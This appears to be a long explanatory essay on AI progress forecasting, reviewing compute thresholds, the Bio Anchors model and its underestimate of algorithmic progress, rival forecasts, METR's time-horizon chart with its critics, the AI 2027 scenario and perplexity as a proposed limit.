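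Nesov was less pessimistic. Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that algorithmic improvements had since cut the computation needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. On those guesses, a threshold of 10²⁶ would only just catch a new model of that strength, and another improvement of the same size would put such a model well below the threshold. Inspectors could lower the threshold each time, but then they would have to watch many more chips, most of them doing something harmless.

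Companies have started to consider other units. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that learns more from the same computation gets a lower loss, so the measure reflects better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who thought it much better than compute alone for that reason. Kaplan agreed that loss was an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models considerably more capable.

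So the field's attachment to compute as a measure was not permanent. But the thresholds already in law are defined by numbers of operations, and researchers can change a unit of measurement much faster than legislators can.

### From takeoff models to AI that does research

The second line of research is easier to attribute to one author. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model described AI that speeds up work on chips and algorithms, and he is still studying that feedback. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks what happens if AI improves only software, so that better algorithms must drive the whole acceleration without more computing power.

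He examines the problem that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers who compare old and new algorithms only at the larger scale will credit the design with a fourfold gain, although much of that gain depended on having more computation. If computation then stops growing, algorithms may improve more slowly than the historical record suggests.

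Davidson concludes that this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but probably not by much. He thinks that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that computation does not grow enough in that time to distort the result badly. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. Cotra's and Davidson's earlier models clearly influenced the research agenda here, because his question would make little sense to someone who had not first separated progress into computation and algorithms, as those models do.

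The models' influence is harder to find in the wider interest in AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 lists such automation as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. *Trust but Verify* lists it as a challenge that California has yet to deal with, and Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. None of these cites a takeoff model as the source of the concern.

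The concern is also much older. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky was writing about self-improving AI long before Open Philanthropy existed. More recently, companies have had direct evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by observing that AI systems are already automating more of the work of building their successors. A company that sees this happening would presumably worry about self-improving AI even if nobody there had read Davidson.

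The takeoff models may have given researchers a way to measure how automation affects AI progress. Anthropic now tracks how much of its AI research is done by AI, which is close to the share of tasks that drives the acceleration in Davidson's model. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Davidson's model has similar bottlenecks. These similarities do not prove that the researchers took their methods from the takeoff models, since any economist asked to measure the effect of automation would probably begin by dividing the work into tasks.

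## Would competing models have caught the error?

Nobody can yet say how wrong Cotra's 2050 forecast was, because transformative AI has not arrived. Her inputs are easier to judge, since there are now several years of data to compare them with. John Crox made that comparison in 2025, using figures from Epoch AI, and Alexander drew on it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to work out where the forecast went wrong.

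### One input from one study

Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's figures show it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. Their predictions for spending and hardware prices were fairly close, even though companies have since spent so much on data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between predicted and actual growth.

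In the one-line version of the model, the new rate closes the gap of 12 orders of magnitude in just under 12 years instead of 22, so the date moves from 2042 to about 2032. Crox's update of Davidson's more elaborate model moved the date from the early 2040s to 2030. The growth rates alone brought it forward only to late 2034, although Alexander attributes the change to them. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed thousands of times less computation than Davidson had thought.

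Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. The only other systematic study she knew of was a 2013 review by Grace, which covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra relied on Christiano's summary of it, which gave a halving time of 13 to 36 months. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to lower these rates for a transformative model.

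Hernandez and Brown's rate works out to 1.7-fold a year, Cotra's adjusted rate is 1.2- to 1.4-fold, and Epoch's figures give threefold. So most of the error was already in Hernandez and Brown's study, and Cotra's adjustment added the remaining 30% or so. With the unadjusted rate, the one-line calculation would have given 2038.

The study probably misled Cotra because it measured progress towards a fixed target that became easier over time. By 2019, matching a classifier from 2012 was easy, and later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. In Epoch AI's 2022 paper *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also used image classifiers but fitted a scaling law to about a hundred of them. They found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling computation every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold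 a year, with a 95% interval for the doubling time of 4 to 25 months. If the rest of Cotra's growth rate stays the same, the ends of that interval give dates of 2029 and 2040.

Even the threefold rate is disputable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines improvements to language models one by one. It attributes a total efficiency gain of two or three times to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, and a combined gain of less than 1.5 times to five other changes. Tripling efficiency every year for five years would multiply it by more than 200, so either most of the gain came from other kinds of improvement, or the rate is too high.

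### What the critics saw

Yudkowsky's 2021 critique, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is written as a series of imagined conversations, beginning in 1988 with Moravec's projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky thought comparisons with biology were of very little use for predicting when it would arrive. He also expected researchers to discover new approaches that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. If existing methods were not going to produce strong AI until the 2050s, he thought, people would probably find better ones before then.

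Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but so far this seems to be because existing methods improved quickly. The best candidate for a new approach is the 2024 models that reason at length before answering. Alexander considers that change too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, or to explain much of the error. Someone who thinks it does count could fairly give Yudkowsky more credit. Either way, a modeller would have struggled to use his warning because he did not offer a better rate.

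The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the faulty input. His main complaint was that the model amounted to assuming that hardware would keep getting cheaper, since with enough computation almost any method would eventually work. That has mattered little so far. He also argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and gave algorithmic progress as another example. He pointed out that Cotra had spent the least time on it and had based her estimate on one paper about image classifiers. He took this as a reason to trust all her numbers less, but didn't suggest that the true rate was faster.

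Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that the rate was too low. He thought that language models were improving faster than image classifiers, and that Cotra had left out gains from better software for running AI chips and from AI that helps with research. He also lowered the compute requirement and gave less weight to the genome and evolution estimates. His best guess for the inputs gave a median of 2036, and a more aggressive version gave 2032. His own forecast was 2041, to leave room for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model.

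But Hobbhahn's halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years means growth of only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. The faster end nearly matches the rate in Hernandez and Brown's study, so he had done little more than undo Cotra's adjustment. Much of the improvement in his date must have come from the lower requirement. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra had, but later said he was probably wrong. He had looked at a high-precision number format, while AI developers were using lower-precision formats that made chips much faster.

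Hobbhahn's more lasting point was that Cotra's model understated the uncertainty, because it used a distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the halving times. If effective compute grows 2-fold, 3.6-fold or 10-fold a year, the same requirement gives a date of 2060, 2042 or 2032 respectively, and a model that includes only the middle rate leaves out most of that range. Cotra let readers change the rates, but the published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

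Other critics would have widened the forecast or moved it later. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called the report the most useful on the subject but doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty much. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* gave reasons why the AI designs of 2022 might never scale up to general intelligence. When Davidson published his takeoff model, Kannegieter sent him a review with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. But being willing to listen doesn't help a modeller decide which of several plausible objections to believe.

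### Was the requirement wrong as well?

Kokotajlo's median of about 2030 looks like the best forecast anyone got from Cotra's spreadsheet. Hobbhahn later wrote that Kokotajlo had consistently better intuitions about timelines than anyone else he knew of. But Kokotajlo, commenting on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, called the compute requirement by far the most important input. He got about 2030 by changing only that and keeping the rest of Cotra's figures.

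Kokotajlo's correction and Alexander's cannot both be fully right. At Cotra's growth rate, a date of 2030 implies a requirement of about 4 × 10²⁸ operations in the one-line version. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs passed that level in 2025, yet the world economy is not growing by 20% to 30% a year. Long delays before companies put AI to use could explain the difference. Otherwise, the requirement may have been too low and the growth rate too slow, and 2030 could still be a good forecast because the two errors offset each other.

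Alexander thinks the requirement was roughly right. He notes that the highest and lowest of the six estimates cancel out, and that using only the medium-horizon estimate barely changes the result. He also rules out the short-horizon estimate because existing systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon concerns training, not the length of task a finished model can do. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence that short-horizon training is enough. The requirement could then be thousands of times lower than the medium-horizon estimate.

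In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem, which Alexander passed on to his readers in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's figure was supposed to be the requirement with 2020 algorithms, but she had partly based it on how human designs compare with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

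Suppose someone had used them in 2010 and arrived at 10³⁵ operations with 2010 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the requirement would have fallen to about 2 × 10³⁰ by 2020. But someone repeating the comparison in 2020 would still get 10³⁵. At the 30% a year that Cotra expected, the two answers would differ only 14-fold, which is easy to overlook in a model that covers so many orders of magnitude. So the low estimate of algorithmic progress may have helped to hide the other problem. Alexander had not heard this point before, and asked whether everyone had missed it.

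In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the former Berkeley researcher gave another explanation, that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out how AI would speed up AI research. Davidson's takeoff model includes that feedback, but AI had barely begun to speed up research in the years when effective compute was exceeding the forecast, so Cotra's omission explains little of the error in the growth rate.

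Correcting the algorithmic rate in 2020 might also have changed the forecast very little. The model had so many adjustable inputs that someone who found 2035 implausible could have raised the requirement until the date looked reasonable again. There is no direct evidence that Cotra did anything like this, and she had only one good study of algorithms to choose from. Still, when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, none of the main reasons she gave was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

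### The rival forecasts

A rival forecast might have exposed the error by giving a much earlier date and prompting people to look for the cause. Most of those available in 2020 and 2021 did the opposite. The figures below combine the forecasts Karnofsky listed in his 2021 table with later ones. They do not all describe the same event, so small differences between them mean little.

| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Even odds by | Separate rate for algorithms |
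|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | about 15% | about 2050 | Yes |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | 8% | after 2100 | No |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 2060 | No |
| Projection from economic history | – | 2043–2065 | No |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | – | 2060 | Yes, for image classifiers |
| Metaculus, two questions (October 2022) | – | 2028 and 2040 | No |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | – | about 2043 | Yes |

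The semi-informative priors come from the Open Philanthropy report, also by Davidson, that uses only the length and scale of past efforts to build transformative AI. This makes it a sensible check on excitement about any one technology, but it leaves out almost everything people know about how AI works, including how fast algorithms are improving, so it could hardly have shown that Cotra underestimated that speed.

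The surveys agreed well with Bio Anchors. Three of them, from 2017 to 2019, put human-level machine intelligence between 2060 and 2068. That is a somewhat harder target than transformative AI, so the small difference from Cotra's date seemed natural. The projection from economic history extended the long-run acceleration of growth, which became explosive between 2043 and 2065. These results fit Cotra's recollection that other methods hardly challenged her view in 2020. None of these methods included a figure for algorithmic progress that she could compare with her own.

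### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the best documented of the rivals. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, do well on programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Metaculus forecasts at the time were 2028 for a weaker set of criteria and 2040 for a stronger one, which was still twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' median.

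Discussion did not bring the superforecasters closer to the people who expected AI sooner. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI specialists rose by 35%. Some teams discussed Bio Anchors and Karnofsky's forecasts as arguments for earlier dates. The superforecasters were so sceptical that Bio Anchors' dates already seemed early to them, and their debates were unlikely to reveal that those dates were too late.

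Hadshar found that the superforecasters expected the computation needed to train an image classifier to halve every 1.6 years. This was faster than Cotra's rate and closer to the truth on the input that caused most of her error. But they were asked about a narrow task, and Cotra had deliberately slowed her rate because she was forecasting something broader. Their spending forecasts were also low enough to cancel any benefit. Many had multiplied the current cost of a large training run by a modest factor, and their median for the largest run of 2024 was $35 million. By one estimate, GPT-4 had already cost $50 million in 2022. Their most aggressive figure for 2030 was $250 million, about half the value of the computing included in Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI.

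The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the tournament's predictions with results on three AI tests and with AI's gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

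Overall, the superforecasters did about as well as the experts on the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Combining everyone's forecasts into a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This gives some support to extending trends, as Cotra did, as long as the trends are right. Combining forecasts helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but nearly everyone guessed too low on AI progress.

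### Independent, detailed and heeded

The field therefore had many rival forecasts, but none that was independent, detailed and widely heeded. The surveys were independent of Open Philanthropy but had no separate components to compare with those in Cotra's model. The semi-informative priors and the economic projection were more detailed, but they came from Open Philanthropy and used quite different evidence. Metaculus gave earlier dates without an explicit model. The forecasting group Samotsvety also expected AI sooner, with a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but it made that forecast in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

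People also paid less attention to the forecasts that might have corrected them. Clarke's respondents deferred to Cotra far more than to Metaculus, which gave 2028 and 2040 in the month they answered. A gap of a decade or more was worth investigating, even if it would have been reasonable to doubt a number with no visible reasoning behind it.

By 2023 there were several detailed models, but they were similar. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch wrote the code for Davidson's model, which kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* changed the compute requirement substantially, replacing the biological estimates with one based on scaling laws for language models. The other three components were still investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, as in Bio Anchors, and Epoch called Cotra's report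 the work most similar to its own. Comparing models like these can reveal an error in a shared input only if someone measures that input again.

Erdil and Besiroglu had done that in 2022, two years after Cotra's draft. Kokotajlo pointed Hadshar to their result while reviewing her work on the tournament. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar accepted that Cotra's rate was too slow, but gave weight to Cotra's argument that progress on narrow tasks overstates progress towards transformative AI. She shortened Cotra's halving times by about 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years, although Erdil and Besiroglu had measured a halving time of nine months. Together with her other changes, this raised the estimated chance that someone could afford the training run by 2050 from 46% to 53%.

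## The time-horizon chart and AI 2027 as the next common reference

In March 2025 METR published a chart that became far better known than anything in Bio Anchors. It plots leading AI models by release date and time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with 50% success. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A month later the scenario *AI 2027* used the trend to forecast AI that would outdo the best human programmers within a few years. By 2026 investors and politicians were using the chart too. The field again had one reference that almost everyone used, but unlike with Bio Anchors, critics had measurements they could check.

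### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A program marks the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or its own test runs. Each AI then gets six attempts at every task.

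For each AI, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(length).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when success and failure are equally likely. That happens at a task length of 2^(a/b), which is the 50% time horizon. Suppose an AI completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, and the curve is symmetrical around 50%, so the horizon is two doublings of half an hour, or two hours.

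The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its 50% horizon does not mean it had an even chance at each two-hour task.

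Bio Anchors also sorted tasks by length. Cotra's effective horizon was the amount of experience a model needs in training to get one useful signal, which nobody could measure directly. METR's measure is also based on the idea that longer tasks are harder for AI, but it applies to finished models, which anyone can test on tasks of known length.

As a forecasting method, the chart is closer to the old comparisons of computers with brains. In both, forecasters estimate the wait by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed, but the chart uses doublings of a time horizon instead of operations per second. Forecasters no longer have to guess how quickly algorithms improve, because the trend includes every source of progress. But they still have to decide what horizon would be enough, because that can't be determined from the chart.

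### Forecasters, investors and senators

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, list some of the chart's uses. *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. Jacob Steinhardt, writing about AI safety, compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian also credit the chart with encouraging calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

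Investors drew the opposite lesson from the same trend line. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on. They projected that agents could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034. One LessWrong contributor who had built a task for METR came to regret doing so because the chart seemed more useful to companies and investors than to the public. Nobody has measured how much investment the chart attracted, but Bio Anchors, with its much smaller readership, could hardly have influenced the field through investors to the same degree.

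Forecasters began using the time horizon's doubling time to update their predictions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made the jump he had thought possible. Cotra, who now works at METR, also forecasts in time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote in early 2026 that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

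The method has also spread to other subjects. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a set of mathematical puzzles and describes the resulting horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, not fixed properties of the AI models.

When so many people use one chart, they can easily count the same evidence twice. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a researcher's new model of when AI will automate most AI research. That model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which comes from the group behind *AI 2027* and relies on METR's time horizons. The two models' forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than two independent forecasts would.

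### What Kwa says it does not show

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 because he thought people were overstating the chart's precision and drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

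A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. AIs usually finish much faster, so the figure does not mean that an AI can work alone for five hours. Some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, so a five-hour horizon also does not mean that every five-hour job can be handed over. The figure applies mainly to software. On tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

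Kwa considered it risky to speculate about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. He stood by the slope of the long-run trend, which he thought mattered much more than any one model's score.

### The update of November 2026

By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the AI models. In January METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR still warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

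Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who cites The Information. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. If the horizon is 40 hours now, the two rates give these dates:

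| Required horizon | Doublings needed | If one takes 3.6 months | If one takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

A tenfold disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by one year at the faster rate and by two at the slower one. The growth rate deserves most of the attention, as it did in Bio Anchors, and it is not obvious that the recent rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. The November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

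The results were weaker on work that requires judgement. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that the staff considered none of them useful. It also gives METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but they suggest that AI is improving at this work and is not yet dependable. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, so applying the 3.6-month figure to research judgement is guesswork.

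*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, had argued that this weakness was built in. A benchmark needs tasks with precise, checkable solutions, and AI companies can train their models on exactly such tasks, so scores will tend to overstate what AI can do on problems where nobody knows in advance what a solution looks like. In the comments, the essayist wrote that METR's paper had mostly just checked whether brute force could solve the tasks. One of the paper's authors called this inaccurate. The essayist corrected the detail but still thought the checks were too narrow to show when AI might transform the world.

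### Slow people and tidy tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that people should stop using the chart. He points out that METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing surroundings or mistakes with serious consequences. On the messier half, no AI in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. He also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the main group have public solutions, which the AI models may have seen in training.

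His most serious criticism concerns the people whose completion times METR used to measure task length. Each task had roughly three successful human attempts, many by contractors whom METR found through its employees' contacts and paid by the hour. On short tasks, the contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If skilled staff are the right comparison, the published horizons are much too long.

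METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but it has answered most of these points elsewhere. It says that its task times are probably too long for experts, and that a two-hour task should be read as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. METR argues that this hardly affects the trend. If every task time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. A forecast would shift by about 3.3 doublings, or one year at the current rate.

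Witkin replies that the errors need not be equal for short and long tasks. Suppose the human times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for ten-hour tasks. The two are then about six doublings apart instead of nine, so a measured doubling time of seven months is really eleven. Kwa conceded a version of this point. A colleague had pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no human times, so METR might have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

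*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is the best test so far. It reanalyses the data, treating the human times as uncertain and accounting for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports METR on the point it cares about most. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger contractors took the harder tasks, but this can't be tested without more data from METR.

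### A flat stretch in the curve

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian accept METR's figures for how long tasks take people but question its formula, which treats every doubling in task length as the same increase in difficulty. When they let the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps look the same on the chart.

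Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted the AIs' results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which date from the era of GPT-4. METR researchers had already tried flexible curves, with a separate curve for each AI, but these had not beaten the simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian succeeded by using one shared curve for all the AIs.

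Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it almost exactly matched METR's chart. So METR's numbers may measure ability well even where they measure time poorly. They also warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks, the range into which forecasters are now extrapolating. On a flat stretch, horizons could rise sharply while AI improved only a little.

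### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with work that AI companies' staff give to AI. His data come from a Google model document and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He finds that horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on METR's scale as on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. For the best models of 1 September, he gets 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure (about 12 minutes).

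Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. The choice of 80% also makes the gap look larger. If a fifth of the requests inside a company fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information, no AI can succeed on more than 80% of requests, and the 80% horizon falls to zero however capable the AI is. Kwa had made the same point about 99% horizons, which a few broken tasks would ruin.

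The gap seems smaller at a 50% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a fifteenth of a working week. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own staff would take, the difference in speed between METR's engineers and contractors could explain most of the remaining gap. The type of work also matters a lot, since the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs AI models.

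Naam's evidence on growth is harder for METR to answer. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If messy tasks or faster staff shortened the horizon by a constant factor, its growth rate would not change. Four months is a short period, and a ceiling on success rates near 80% could also slow the apparent growth. Still, this is the comparison most worth repeating, because METR's defence of the chart depends on its slope.

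### How *AI 2027* used the trend

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that millions of people, including the US Vice President, have read, watched or heard it, and calls METR's measure the main input to the scenario's timelines. A supplement to the scenario forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, partly by extrapolating METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task such a system would have to complete.

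The most disputed assumption was how the trend would continue. Besides steady exponential growth, AI 2027 gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, so the AI reaches any horizon within 40 months. Steady growth would produce ten doublings in that time. Lifland argued that going from a horizon of 100 years to 1,000 years is probably much easier for an AI than going from one day to ten, since an AI that can plan for a century has few new skills left to learn.

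The pseudonymous critic titotal examined the model's code and equations in June 2025. He objected that the superexponential curve had no empirical support and was an arbitrary choice, and that the authors had set other parameters by judgement when they could have fitted them to data. A graph they had posted on social media also did not represent the model's typical output.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They accepted that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also agreed that it might have been better to leave out a benchmark whose forecasts conflicted with their horizon trend, and admitted that even their "exponential" case sped up once AI began to help with research. Lifland later said the corrections might move their median significantly. By then, an updated version of the model had median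 dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, with a 25% to 40% chance of their arrival by the end of 2027.

Lifland defended publishing the model, calling it the "least bad" timelines model available and challenging others to do better, much as Karnofsky had defended publishing Bio Anchors. One commenter answered that a technical analysis should not get credit for being better than its rivals. The commenter argued that anyone who chooses a curve that is very sensitive to its parameters, and then chooses the parameters that feel right, might as well draw the line by hand. Lifland conceded that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast, but said that Kokotajlo had moved his expected date back to 2028 in significant part because of the model. This is rare direct evidence of a timelines model changing someone's belief, though Kokotajlo helped make the model.

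The later AI Futures Model is still sensitive to the same assumption. Kwa noted that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Even so, Naam observed in November 2026 that the group's leaders still expected extremely fast progress fairly soon.

Commentators now judge events against the timeline in *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. He describes this as several months ahead of the scenario. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on the investigation, writes that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within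 a year.

In the same month, Naam found that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 110 times too long for the work inside OpenAI and Google. *AI 2027* was therefore too cautious by METR's measure and far too optimistic about AI's abilities by Naam's. Both findings could be right, because METR's finding about Anthropic mostly concerns the speed of progress, while Naam's concerns the level AI has reached on everyday research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report.

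### A limit measured in perplexity

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Companies would need a common measure to know when they had reached a limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which is the pretraining loss on a different scale:

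perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p),

where p is the probability the AI gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the average is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, and the perplexity is 4. The AI was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better.

Perplexity avoids several problems with time horizons. Measuring it doesn't require contractors or the invention of month-long tasks. But it lacks what made METR's chart popular, because a legislator can't tell from a perplexity of 4 what an AI can do.

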